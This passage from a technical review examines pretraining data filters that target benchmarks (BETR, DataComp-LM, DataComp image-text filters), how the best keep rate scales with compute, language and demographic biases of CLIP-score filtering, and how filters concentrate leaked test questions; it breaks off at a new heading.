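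DataComp-LM's filter came within 0.1 points of the filter aimed at the Noncore questions themselves, though the two agreed on only 32% of the documents in their top 10%. The two BETR filters agreed on 47%, yet their models had quite different strengths. Several different selections of text can do about equally well on the same set of tests, and there seems to be no single pool of good text that all successful filters select.

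### Did aiming at BETR Core harm other abilities?

The fairest baseline for the filter aimed at BETR Core is the unfiltered crawl, since it has no quality filter that could have favored either set of tests. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, the models trained on filtered and unfiltered text both score 44.2 on BETR Noncore. On Nemotron-CC, the filtered model scores 48.5 and the unfiltered one 45.0. Aiming at BETR Core therefore did not lower the average score on the other tasks, but rival filters scored higher on both crawls.

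The average on DCLM-RefinedWeb did not change, but accuracy rose on some kinds of Noncore task and fell on others. The table shows how much accuracy changed on each kind when text was selected to match BETR Core, compared with no filter.

| Kind of task | Number of benchmarks | DCLM-RefinedWeb | Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic problem solving | 15 | −1.7 | +2.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 8 | +0.3 | +5.7 |
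| Commonsense reasoning | 8 | +0.7 | +3.1 |
| Language understanding | 4 | +3.5 | +3.7 |
| World knowledge | 4 | +1.1 | +1.2 |

Symbolic tasks, such as arithmetic, word problems and logic puzzles, make up 15 of the 39 benchmarks, and the drop in accuracy on them cancels the gains on the others. No benchmark in BETR Core is devoted to such problems, so a filter aimed at BETR Core was unlikely to keep much text about them. The loss of 1.7 points may be real harm, but accuracy on these tasks is only a little over 20%, Mizrahi and colleagues report no run-to-run variation for BETR Noncore, and the same kind of filter improved results on symbolic tasks when applied to Nemotron-CC.

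A fall in arithmetic scores is a different problem from a test-specific gain, since a change in training text can make a model better at common sense in general and worse at arithmetic. The Noncore tests of common sense are better for detecting a test-specific gain. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, targeting BETR Core added 2.6 points on HellaSwag and 2.5 on PIQA, but only 0.7 on the eight Noncore tests of common sense, so much of the gain apparently did not extend to the other tests. On Nemotron-CC, it added 3.2 and 2.1 points on the two targeted tests and 3.1 on the eight others, so that improvement seems to have been general. The tests differ in difficulty, so their points are not strictly comparable, but the results on the two crawls do point to different conclusions.

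Goodhart's law applies to selection here, because a developer choosing among the DCLM-RefinedWeb filters by BETR Core score would pick the one that adds nothing on BETR Noncore. But the results don't show that the winning model became less capable overall. The large runs on DCLM-RefinedWeb show what El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further is useless for the goal. On Nemotron-CC, further optimization still helped. The strong form, in which further optimization harms the goal, appears more clearly when a filter targets a single benchmark.

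Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim more broadly in *Benchmark Shadows* that data aligned with benchmarks limits how widely a model's abilities develop. But their controlled experiments don't select text for its similarity to benchmarks. In one, they kept a random 10% of the documents from the first half of training and repeated each ten times. In another, a language model rewrote the documents from that half in simpler, more common words. Both changes reduce variety, as a strict filter also might, but neither experiment shows what a filter such as BETR does to a model.

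### Aiming at many benchmarks

Mizrahi and colleagues are more hopeful about targeting than their remarks on Goodhart's law suggest. They argue that benchmarks reflect which tasks people consider useful, so text that resembles a wide range of benchmarks should be useful in general. Their evidence is how well the filter aimed at BETR Noncore did on BETR Core. In the largest runs, it scored 1.7 points above the no-filter baseline on both crawls and slightly above DataComp-LM's filter.

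On DCLM-RefinedWeb, selecting text to match the Core benchmarks (BETR Core) raised the Core score by 3.2 points, and selecting text to match entirely different benchmarks (BETR Noncore) raised it by 1.7, so about half of the gain was available without knowing the tests. On Nemotron-CC, the gains were 2.6 and 1.7 points, so the share was about two thirds. The rest of the gain depends on targeting the Core benchmarks, and may include both test-specific gains and real improvements in abilities that BETR Noncore doesn't cover.

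A benchmark target also worked better than most collections of reputedly good text. Mizrahi and colleagues ran BETR with several such collections as the target and trained models on 140 billion tokens. Their BETR Core averages were:

| Target | BETR Core |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0 |
| GitHub (computer code) | 52.3 |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 52.6 |
| English Wikipedia | 55.9 |
| StackExchange (question-and-answer forums) | 56.3 |
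| OpenHermes 2.5 + ELI5, DataComp-LM's examples | 60.2 |
| DM Mathematics (school-level problems) | 60.4 |
| BETR Noncore | 60.9 |

Selecting text to match mathematics problems worked surprisingly well, given that no benchmark in the set was devoted to mathematics. Their format of short questions with answers doesn't seem to explain this, because StackExchange also consists of questions and answers, and selecting text to match it hardly helped. BETR Noncore scored only 0.5 points higher than the mathematics target, about one and a half times the standard deviation expected for the difference between two runs.

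Mizrahi and colleagues then put the 39 Noncore benchmarks in two random orders and aimed filters at the first 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 39 in each. The BETR Core average stayed roughly level up to five benchmarks and rose steadily after that, in both orders and on both crawls. This is the best evidence that adding benchmarks to the target protects against targeting too narrowly.

The rise may also have occurred because a larger target is more likely to include a benchmark that closely resembles one in BETR Core. BETR Noncore contains OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science as ARC does, and a set of Jeopardy! clues, which resemble TriviaQA's questions. When the filter targeted BETR Noncore, scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, which have no obvious counterparts there, fell below the unfiltered model's. In the largest runs on DCLM-RefinedWeb, HellaSwag fell from 60.5 to 58.3 and PIQA from 80.7 to 79.4,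 with similar falls on Nemotron-CC. So even a target of 39 benchmarks reduced performance on a kind of task it left out. Repeating the experiment without the closely similar benchmarks would show how much of the benefit comes from the target's breadth.

BETR Core was not completely held out from this filter either. Mizrahi and colleagues say they did not revise the Noncore target in response to BETR Core results, but they did compare BETR Core averages to choose BETR's design, including the best-rank score and whether to treat each question as a separate target. Those choices raised the average by up to four points when the filter was targeted at BETR Core. They probably help less with a different target, because a handful of design choices can carry only a little information about the tests. Still, a lead of a few tenths of a point over DataComp-LM's filter is small enough that this kind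 of advantage could explain it.

### An independent test of BETR

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance and two American universities, tests BETR on a smaller scale. The researchers trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens selected from a pool of 150 billion. They built a separate filter for each of six benchmarks and tested each model on the benchmark its filter targeted. BETR averaged 48.8%, compared with 44.9% for random selection and 47.4% for FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

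When the researchers targeted all six benchmarks together, BETR averaged 44.4%, slightly worse than random selection. Its TriviaQA accuracy was 11.6%, compared with 15.6% for random selection. Joint targeting had given the best average in the experiments by Mizrahi and colleagues at Apple, but they combined the benchmarks differently, putting all the questions into one ranking. The later study gave each benchmark a sixth of the token budget, selected pages for each separately, and merged the results without removing duplicates. Each selection was therefore very strict, and pages that suited several benchmarks entered the corpus more than once. The researchers also promote a rival method, which compares texts by the neurons they activate in a language model and which performed much better under the same merging rule.

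### A filter that is right for small models can be too strict for large ones

Most of these experiments kept 10% of the tokens. To see whether that was the best choice, Mizrahi and colleagues aimed BETR at BETR Core on Nemotron-CC with keep rates of 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%, and trained models of many sizes. The strictest filter won with little computing, and looser filters overtook it as computing increased. They summarize the trend for Nemotron-CC as

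F(C) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25,

where F is the best keep rate in percent and C is the number of operations in the training run. With this exponent, 16 times as much computing doubles the best keep rate. On DCLM-RefinedWeb they found a weaker trend, F(C) = 6 × 10⁻³ × C^0.14, for which doubling takes about 140 times as much computing. The table shows what the two formulas give, with some uncertainty because the published constants are rounded.

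| Operations | Best keep rate, Nemotron-CC | Best keep rate, DCLM-RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4% | 4% |
| 10²¹ | 7% | 5% |
| 10²² | 13% | 7% |
| 10²³ | 22% | 10% |

Mizrahi and colleagues report that the best keep rate for Nemotron-CC rises from 3% at 10²⁰ operations to 30% at 10²³, rounding to the nearest rate they tried. A run at DataComp-LM's smallest scale takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, so a developer who tuned the keep rate there would choose roughly 3%. If the Nemotron-CC formula holds, that rate would discard most of the text that would help a model trained with 5,000 times as much computing.

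The 30% figure is an extrapolation. The largest runs behind the curves used about 6 × 10²¹ operations, and the curve for the other crawl gives only 10% at 10²³. The formulas also assume that developers enlarge the model and the training set together. In practice, developers often train a fairly small model for much longer, because it is cheaper to run afterwards. When the model was fixed at 6.6 billion parameters, the best keep rate rose much more slowly, and the fitted curve gives about 10% for 1.4 trillion tokens and 13% for 15 trillion. There is fairly good evidence that the best keep rate rises with computing, but how much it rises depends on the crawl and on how the developer uses the extra computing.

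Repetition is one reason strict filters do worse in long runs. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), Goyal, Maini and colleagues had already found this effect in CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. They filtered a pool of 128 million captioned pictures. When the model trained on 32 million pictures, counting repeats, keeping the top 10% to 20% of the pool worked best. At 640 million, looser filters worked better. A 10% filter leaves 12.8 million pictures, so the model trains on each one an average of 2.5 times in the short run and 50 times in the long one.

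In the runs that compared keep rates, Mizrahi and colleagues went through each training set at most once, so they suggest a second reason, that larger models can learn from noisier and more varied text. Hidden repetition may still play a part, because a strict filter could easily keep several versions of the same page. DCLM-RefinedWeb contains many near-duplicates, and Nemotron-CC includes up to five rewrites of its best pages.

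The shortage of text is severe for commercial training runs. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC is about 630 billion tokens, so a model trained on 15 trillion would have to repeat it about 24 times. Su and colleagues built Nemotron-CC because they thought filters that remove about 90% of the data were unsuitable for such long runs. They estimate that DataComp-LM's corpus has only about one trillion distinct tokens and FineWeb-Edu 0.2 trillion. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC, and it scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size. This shows that a large, less selective corpus can support a strong model. They did not train a second model on 15 trillion tokens from a strictly filtered corpus, so the result doesn't show how much the looser filter contributed.

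The best keep rates in Apple's study also depend on the test. Mizrahi and colleagues measured them on BETR Core, using a filter aimed at the same tests. A genre that always passes the filter becomes 33 times as common at a 3% keep rate, but only about three times as common at 30%. Part of the strict filter's advantage in small runs could therefore come from training on a larger share of text that resembles the ten tests. The best keep rate for BETR Noncore might be higher at every scale, but Mizrahi and colleagues report no runs that would settle this.

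## Image-text filters in DataComp

Two years before Mizrahi and colleagues searched a crawl for pages that resemble benchmark questions, another group built a filter for DataComp, the image-text testbed that came before DataComp-LM. The filter searches for pictures that resemble those in a benchmark.

### How CLIP learns

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns a picture into an embedding and the other does the same for a caption. During training, the model receives a batch of captioned pictures from the web and has to work out which caption belongs to which picture. If s_ij is a scaled measure of how similar the embeddings of picture i and caption j are, the model gives picture i's own caption the probability

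p_i = exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij),

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. Training raises this probability, along with the matching one for finding the right picture for a caption. To test the model on photos of food, a researcher writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a pancake", and takes the caption closest to the photo as the model's answer. Researchers call this zero-shot testing, because the model gets no training on the test's own examples. Everything it knows about pancakes has to come from captioned pictures on the web.

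OpenAI never released CLIP's training data. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), it consisted of about 400 million image-text pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 search queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. The makers of LAION, a family of open replacements, filtered with the finished CLIP model instead. They kept a pair if its CLIP score, the similarity between the image's embedding and the caption's embedding, was high enough.

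### The pool, the scales and the tests

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, set out to compare such filters under equal conditions. They took picture addresses and captions from Common Crawl, downloaded about 16.8 billion pictures, and removed unsafe content and near-duplicates of test images. From the rest they drew a pool of 12.8 billion pairs. Participants filter the pool, or a random part of it, and train a CLIP model with fixed code at one of four scales:

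| Scale | Pairs in the pool | Pairs seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 12.8 million | 12.8 million |
| Medium | 128 million | 128 million |
| Large | 1.28 billion | 1.28 billion |
| Xlarge | 12.8 billion | 12.8 billion |

A run takes about 4 GPU-hours at the smallest scale and about 40,000 at the largest. Unlike in DataComp-LM, the pool is no larger than the training budget, so any filter causes the model to see some pairs more than once. If a filter keeps 11% of the pool, the model trains on each remaining pair about nine times. A filter therefore does well in the comparison when the pairs it keeps are good enough to make up for the repetition.

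DataComp then evaluates every model on 38 zero-shot tests. According to *NeuCLIP* (2025), the model chooses a category in 35 of them and matches pictures with captions or other text in the other three. The categories range from everyday objects to land use in satellite images and tumors in tissue samples. One test is ImageNet, and six others are variants of it that use, for example, sketches or newly collected photos. Gadre and colleagues also kept three test sets secret for a year to guard against overfitting.

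### A filter built around ImageNet

The simplest strong filter kept the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores. Another used ImageNet directly:

1. It kept pairs with English captions that were not too short.
2. It sorted the remaining pictures into 100,000 clusters by their CLIP embeddings.
3. For every picture in ImageNet's training set, it found the nearest cluster.
4. It kept the pictures in those clusters and discarded the others.

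The winning filter at the largest scale kept only the pairs that passed both tests. Gadre and colleagues released the remaining 1.4 billion pairs as DataComp-1B. The filter used ImageNet's training pictures and not its test pictures, but both sets show the same categories and come from the same sources.

The table gives the scores at the largest scale, multiplied by 100. The column for the other 31 tests comes from removing ImageNet and its variants from the published averages, so rounding could shift its values by about 0.1.

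| Filter | ImageNet | Six variants | Other 31 tests | All 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 62.1 |
| LAION-2B's rules | 75.5 | 63.7 | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| CLIP score, top 30% | 76.4 | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| CLIP score and ImageNet clusters | 79.2 | 67.9 | 65.6 | 66.3 |

OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size scored 75.5 on ImageNet, so a model trained on public data with a simple filter beat it by 3.7 points using the same amount of computing. Compared with no filter, the winning filter raised scores by 6.9 points on ImageNet and 3.6 on the 31 unrelated tests, so much of the benefit of filtering evidently extended beyond ImageNet.

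The benefit of adding the ImageNet clusters is less clear. The next table shows how much the combined filter gained over the CLIP score alone at each scale.

| Scale | ImageNet | Six variants | Other 31 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −1.2 | −1.0 | −3.3 |
| Medium | +2.4 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Large | +5.3 | +3.4 | +0.2 |
| Xlarge | +2.8 | +2.4 | +1.0 |

At the medium and large scales, the clusters raised scores on ImageNet and its variants but barely changed scores on the other tests. Seven of the 38 tests belong to the ImageNet family, and they account for roughly 85% of the rise in the average at the large scale. At the largest scale, the other tests gained about a point as well. The combined filter also required English captions, which the CLIP score filter did not, so the clusters may not explain all of these changes.

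The gains on the variants show that the models had become better at recognizing ImageNet's categories, even in drawings, and had not just learned the look of its photos. At most scales, though, this improvement would have been of little use to a developer who wanted a model for satellite images.

Gadre and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between ImageNet accuracy and the 38-test average across their experiments. But ImageNet can't replace the full set of tests, because accuracy on some of them fell as ImageNet accuracy rose.

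### Good classifiers and good filters

The CLIP score depends on the model that computes it, but a CLIP model with higher ImageNet accuracy does not necessarily make a better filter. In *Data Filtering Networks* (2023), Fang, Jose and colleagues used many CLIP models to filter DataComp's medium pool and trained a new model on each result. The new models' ImageNet accuracy was uncorrelated with that of the models that had done the filtering. One filtering model chose training data as well as OpenAI's CLIP models did, although its ImageNet accuracy was 30% lower. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) also reports that a model stronger than OpenAI's CLIP did not filter better.

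How well a filtering model worked depended on the quality of its own training data. Fang and colleagues started with 10 million pairs from a clean collection and replaced more and more of them with raw web pairs. The filtering model's ImageNet accuracy declined gradually, but its usefulness as a filter dropped as soon as a small share of the pairs were raw. A model trained on mismatched captions is presumably less able to detect them, even if it still recognizes most objects.

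Fang and colleagues built their best filter by further training OpenAI's smallest standard CLIP model on 357 million pairs whose captions people had verified. They then fine-tuned it on the training sets of ImageNet and of COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of captioned photos. All three have tests in DataComp's suite. They used the filter to select the top 15% of the 12.8 billion pairs, which became DFN-2B. A large model trained on DFN-2B scored 81.4 on ImageNet and 66.9 on the 38-test average, compared with 79.2 and 66.3 for DataComp-1B.

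Fang and colleagues also built datasets using a filter without the fine-tuning. The table shows how much the filter's fine-tuning added to the scores of two models of the same design. The last column again comes from the published averages, with an uncertainty of about 0.1.

| Training | ImageNet | Six variants | Three matching tests | Other 28 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 billion pairs | +5.4 | +3.2 | +1.7 | +0.3 |
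| 12.8 billion pairs | +3.3 | +2.4 | +1.4 | −1.2 |

In the longer run, fine-tuning the filter raised scores on the tests it was aimed at and lowered the average on the others by 1.2 points. The average over all 38 tests fell from 61.2 to 60.9. A developer who looked mainly at ImageNet would have kept the fine-tuning, even though the full suite gave a slight reason to drop it. These seem to be single runs, so the 1.2-point drop could partly be noise, but it fits the pattern in DataComp's medium and large results.

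Using a filter to target ImageNet still produced less narrow gains than training on ImageNet. At the large scale, adding ImageNet's training set to the training data raised ImageNet accuracy by 13.3 points but lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on ObjectNet, a variant with household objects in unusual positions. Fine-tuning the filter on ImageNet raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.4 points and ObjectNet accuracy by 2.5. The filter selects only from web images, and their variety probably keeps the model from learning the peculiarities of a single dataset.

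There is also some evidence of gains outside the suite. Fang and colleagues' large model, when connected to a language model to answer questions about pictures, beat OpenAI's CLIP by 1.3 to 2.8 points on three tests. But two of the three use photos from COCO, so they are not entirely independent of the filter.

### Newer ways of aiming at the tests

*Filter Like You Test* (2025) targets a test even more directly, using the loss on a downstream dataset to train a scoring model that chooses which image-text pairs to keep. At each step, the scoring model rates a batch of web pairs, and a CLIP model trains on the batch with more weight on the highly rated pairs. The method then adjusts the scoring model to lower the updated CLIP model's loss on the downstream data. Because the downstream data shapes the filter at every step, instead of only being used to choose among a few finished filters, tests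 from other sources are more important for judging it.

Developers can also automate the cycle of trying a filter, checking the score and revising. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), a coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, writes a filter for DataComp's small pool, gets the suite score of a model trained on the filtered data, and writes another filter. Each cycle takes about four hours on one H100. This is the adaptive reuse of a test discussed earlier, and it can now run day and night.

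Rewriting captions is an alternative to discarding them. *HQ-CLIP* (2025) used a large vision-language model to write new captions for about 150 million pictures. The resulting model found the right match for 52.5% of items on COCO and 77.9% on Flickr30k, compared with 51.9% and 77.3% for a model trained on DFN-2B. The leads are small, but DFN-2B is more than ten times as large as the recaptioned dataset, and its filter was fine-tuned on COCO and Flickr30k.

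Filter scores from different years have become harder to compare because DataComp distributes the web addresses of images, not the images themselves, and the addresses stop working. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that 22.3% of the medium pool was gone by June 2024. Two papers from June 2026 use the small pool of 12.8 million pairs, but *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) worked with 11.49 million of them and the coding-agent study with 8.77 million. A new filter's score is therefore comparable with an old filter's only if someone reruns the old filter on the same surviving images.

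### What a CLIP filter removes

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited the filter that keeps the top 30% of image-text pairs by CLIP score. They applied it to DataComp's small pool and compared how often different kinds of pairs passed.

English captions made up 35.5% of their sample and passed 48% of the time. By the formula used earlier for genres of text, their share of the filtered data is 0.355 × 0.48 / 0.30 ≈ 0.57. Captions in other languages passed about 20% of the time overall. OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, so CLIP may well give a low score to an accurate caption in Thai.

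Pairs from websites with Western country domains generally passed the filter more often than pairs from elsewhere. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the gap was smaller and sometimes absent, which suggests that much of it is due to language. The filter also favored stock-photo sites, whose business depends on accurate captions.

Hong and colleagues found that pairs whose captions contained words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" passed the filter less often than pairs with other identity words. They also ran commercial face-analysis software on 100,000 pictures. Among the about 11,000 with exactly one detected face, the software labeled 42% more faces male than female before filtering and 64% more afterwards. They call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removes a larger share of a group that was already smaller. In both age groups, the more numerous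 gender also passed more often (female below 20, male above). Race did not fit the pattern, because pictures that a rough automatic method classed as showing Black people passed more often than those it classed as showing white people, who were the majority.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they identified all these groups through software guesses or keyword searches. The audit also can't separate the filter's treatment of a group from the captioning habits of the websites where the group appears. They trained no models, so the audit alone doesn't show that anyone gets worse results.

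### Higher on ImageNet, lower elsewhere

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained SigLIP models, which are closely related to CLIP, on three versions of a Google collection of captioned web pictures: pairs with English captions only, pairs from the whole world, and the same worldwide pairs with all captions machine-translated into English. They trained three models on each version, and each model processed 10 billion pairs during training. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

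| Test | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, finding the caption | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| COCO, finding the picture | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 |
| Dollar Street (household objects in 63 countries) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GLDv2 (landmarks in 84 countries) | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| GeoDE (objects in six world regions) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
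| MaRVL (concepts from five language communities) | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |

A developer who chose a filter by its ImageNet and COCO scores would keep only English captions, and the model would become worse at recognizing landmarks and household goods in much of the world. Dollar Street is the most useful comparison because Pouget and colleagues matched its items to ImageNet's categories. The English-only model does better on ImageNet but worse on Dollar Street's pictures of the same kinds of object in homes around the world. At least part of its lead on ImageNet is therefore a test-specific gain.

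The loss is mostly on images from poorer households. The English-only model recognized 62.4% of objects in the highest-income homes and 29.9% in the lowest-income homes, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated worldwide data, the gap was 27.4 points.

Dropping the language filter did not by itself improve every score. With untranslated captions, the gains on Dollar Street and GeoDE were 0.3 and 0.2 points, within the variation between runs. The category names in these tests are English, so a model that learned the Turkish word for an object may still be marked wrong. Pouget and colleagues also tested the picture network alone, having it predict the country of a GeoDE photo from up to 25 examples per country. The version trained on untranslated captions scored 37.1%, the translated one 36.5% and the English-only one 23.2%.

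They also checked whether a quality filter would change the result. After removing the roughly 60% of pairs whose pictures and captions had low similarity, they trained one model on English data and one on translated worldwide data. The English-only model still led by 0.6 points on ImageNet and trailed by 2.2 on Dollar Street and 2.5 on GLDv2.

### Remedies and later evidence

Pouget and colleagues tried two ways of recovering the ImageNet score without losing performance on images from the rest of the world. They either trained on translated worldwide data and switched to English-only data near the end, or mixed the two throughout.

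| Training data | ImageNet | GLDv2 |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 70.4 | 43.8 |
| Worldwide, translated | 68.2 | 49.5 |
| Worldwide, then English for the last sixth | 70.3 | 45.9 |
| Mixture, five parts English to one worldwide | 70.3 | 46.4 |
| Mixture, equal parts | 69.7 | 48.3 |

Both methods gained two points or more on landmarks with almost no loss on ImageNet. Larger landmark gains did lower the ImageNet score, so the trade-off was milder but remained. For a developer who already has a worldwide model, switching late takes much less compute.

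*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) translated the captions in a DataComp pool into English before computing CLIP scores. Training on the translated captions beat training on the originals, but only when the researchers filtered the whole pool again after translating it. This makes sense if the English-trained filter had been discarding good pairs because of their language.

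Larger datasets have not removed the problem. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared training on 10 billion and 100 billion web pairs, with equal compute and no quality or language filter. With the larger dataset, the largest model's error rate on ImageNet fell only from 25.6% to 24.9%, and there was no significant difference across the established tests. Its error rate at identifying where Dollar Street photos were taken fell from 59.1% to 53.7%. A developer who looked only at the established tests would conclude that the extra 90 billion pairs were nearly useless. Wang and colleagues also report that filtering by CLIP score reduced cultural diversity even when they started from 100 billion pairs.

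*SigLIP 2* (2025) suggests that a developer can do well on ImageNet without restricting the data to English. Its multilingual model scores 78.2% on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for a SigLIP model of the same size. On XM3600, which has captions in 36 languages, it finds the right picture 40.3% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the SigLIP model. SigLIP 2's training also differed in other ways, so the data may not explain the ImageNet gain. XM3600 is a poor test of a model's knowledge of the world outside the West. Pouget and colleagues found no significant difference on it between their English-only and worldwide models when the captions were in English. They suspect that tourists took most of its pictures from non-Western countries.

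## Leaked test questions that pass the filter

Gadre and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the test images from DataComp's pool of captioned pictures before releasing it. Li and colleagues left any test questions in the DataComp-LM text pool so that other researchers could study contamination, whose effect on scores was still largely unclear. They released tools for finding the questions and asked entrants to report how much their training sets overlapped with the tests. A filter applied to this pool can therefore let test questions through, and a strict filter can make them a larger share of the remaining data.

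### How filtering concentrates leaks

The formula given earlier for a genre's share of the corpus also applies to leaked pages (those containing a test question with its answer). If a filter with keep rate k retains each leaked page with probability q, it multiplies leaked pages' share of the corpus by q/k. Since q is at most 1, this factor is at most 1/k. The maximum is 20 for a keep rate of 5%, 10 for the 10% that DataComp-LM used, and 5 for a keep rate of 20%. The *FLUX* pipeline accepts a page if either of two classifiers selects it, and its classifiers keep 26.88% of the tokens they score, so its maximum is about 3.7.

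Filtering changes how many copies of a leaked question the model reads, though it doesn't create new ones. If a developer trains on 200 billion tokens from a crawl of 2 trillion without a filter, the training data is a random tenth of the crawl, and a particular leaked page has a one-in-ten chance of being in it. If the developer instead uses a filter that keeps 10% of the crawl, and the page passes, the model is certain to read it.

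A high concentration factor doesn't by itself change the ranking of filters. If two filters both keep 10% of the crawl and let every leaked page through, the leaks help their models equally. Leaks favor one filter over another only if its q/k is higher, because it rates test questions more highly or because it is stricter.

### Planting test questions among web pages

Researchers can measure q by hiding test questions in a crawl and seeing where a classifier ranks them. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) did this in *GAPERON*, a report on French-English language models from the research institute Inria. They used 35 items: 15 from five MMLU subjects, 10 from GSM8K and 10 from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They made each item into a short document containing the question, any answer options and the solution, and mixed the 35 documents with 99,965 pages from the FineWeb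 corpus.

Four classifiers then ranked all 100,000 documents. DataComp-LM's classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K item in its top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked test items high. The classifier that Godey and colleagues built for their own models did not noticeably favor test items. It was trained on ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, which gave no special credit for teaching material or answering a question.

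Godey and colleagues point out that keeping only the top 5% of pages ranked by DataComp-LM's classifier would make leaked items of this kind about 20 times as common in the training data. Li and colleagues kept 10% of pages, which would make such items 10 times as common.

The experiment is small. All 25 items passed, but the true pass rate could still be as low as 89% (at 95% confidence). Even that figure assumes the items were a random sample of both tests, and the MMLU items came from only five of its 57 subjects. The bigger problem is that the planted documents were very clean, while a real leaked question usually sits in a longer page, among menus, advertisements, comments and other questions. A fastText classifier averages over all the words on a page, so the surrounding text can pull the score down. The planted documents also looked much like the classifier's positive examples, which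 were instructions and questions with direct answers. The pass rate for real leaks is therefore probably lower than the experiment suggests, but some do get through. Godey and colleagues found a website that lists many of MMLU's electrical engineering questions with answers and explanations, and its content is in DataComp-LM's filtered corpus.

### Searching real corpora

The planted-item experiment was meant to explain an earlier finding. Godey and colleagues had searched the training data of OLMo 1 and OLMo 2, two generations of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, for the exact text of MMLU's questions. They found 24% of the questions in OLMo 2's data and 1% in OLMo 1's. Most of OLMo 2's data comes from DataComp-LM's corpus, so the classifier is an obvious possible cause of the difference.

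The 24% includes false positives. Some MMLU questions read only "Which of the following statements is true?", and finding that sentence on the web isn't evidence of a leak. The search also misses questions whose web copies are formatted slightly differently. The two corpora differ in their sources as well as their filters, so the comparison can't isolate the classifier's effect.

Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public website, reports how much of each test appears in several corpora. The table compares the percentage of test items that appear in DataComp-LM's corpus with the percentages for six Common Crawl releases from 2025.

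| Benchmark | DataComp-LM's corpus | Single 2025 crawls, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 28.4 | 9.0–13.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 34.1 | 3.1–11.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 31.7 | 5.4–9.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 15.6 | 12.2–30.2 |
| GSM8K | 0.4 | 0.7–74.2 |
| GPQA | 0.0 | 0.7–2.7 |
| HellaSwag | 0.0 | 0.0–0.1 |

The high rates for MMLU and ARC don't demonstrate concentration, though they may reflect it, because DataComp-LM's corpus draws on 89 crawls and each figure in the last column draws on only one. A question has more chances to appear in 89 crawls. Filtering a fixed set of pages can't raise the share of test questions found in it, because filtering only removes pages. Concentration affects how often the model reads the questions that remain. Measuring it directly would require counting the copies of each question in the same crawl before and after filtering, relative to the total amount of text.

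The amount of GSM8K that leaks can vary widely between crawls. One 2025 crawl contained 74.2% of its questions, while the crawls just before and after it contained 0.7% and 7.3%. The crawler had probably reached a page or site that listed most of the test. On that crawl, GSM8K's pass rate may depend on how a filter scores a few pages, so two filters that score most pages similarly could let through very different amounts of the test.

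### Scores on the questions that matched

If leaked questions raise scores, a model should do better on the questions found in its training data than on the rest. Godey and colleagues tested this on MMLU. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the questions found in its data. But models trained on other data also did better on those same questions. The gap was 8.4 points for Llama 3.1, 6.4 for EuroLLM, 5.1 for Qwen 2 and 3.8 for Lucie, a French open model.

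These models may have read the same web pages, or the matched questions may be easier. A question that appears word for word on the web may test a well-known fact, which a model can learn from many other pages. The comparison can't separate these explanations. If leaks caused all of OLMo 2's 6.2-point gap, they added 0.24 × 6.2 ≈ 1.5 points to its MMLU score. The eight other models that had not deliberately trained on test sets had an average gap of 5.7 points. If leaks caused only OLMo 2's excess over that average, they added about 0.1 points, although this estimate is too low if the other models had also read leaked questions.

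The evidence is a little clearer for HellaSwag. For the items based on WikiHow articles, Godey and colleagues searched OLMo 2's data for the last sentence of the prompt followed by the correct ending. They found 19% of the items, typically 12 times each. OLMo 2's smallest model scored 4.3 points higher on these than on WikiHow items overall, while the gaps for seven other models ranged from 0.5 to 2.6 points. OLMo 2's gap is about 2.7 points larger than the average of the others. Since the matched items make up about 13% of HellaSwag, the effect on the whole test would be about a third of a point.

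The contamination monitor gives a rate of 0.0% for HellaSwag in DataComp-LM's corpus, which seems to contradict this. The results probably differ because the searches looked for different text. Infini-gram mini asks contributors of reading tests to submit the context or passage, whereas Godey and colleagues looked for one sentence and its ending. A WikiHow article is also a borderline case of contamination, because it contains the correct ending in its natural place but not the question or the three wrong endings. Godey and colleagues recommend using different sources for training and testing, because a shared source makes it hard to tell ability from indirect leakage.

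### Removing the matches

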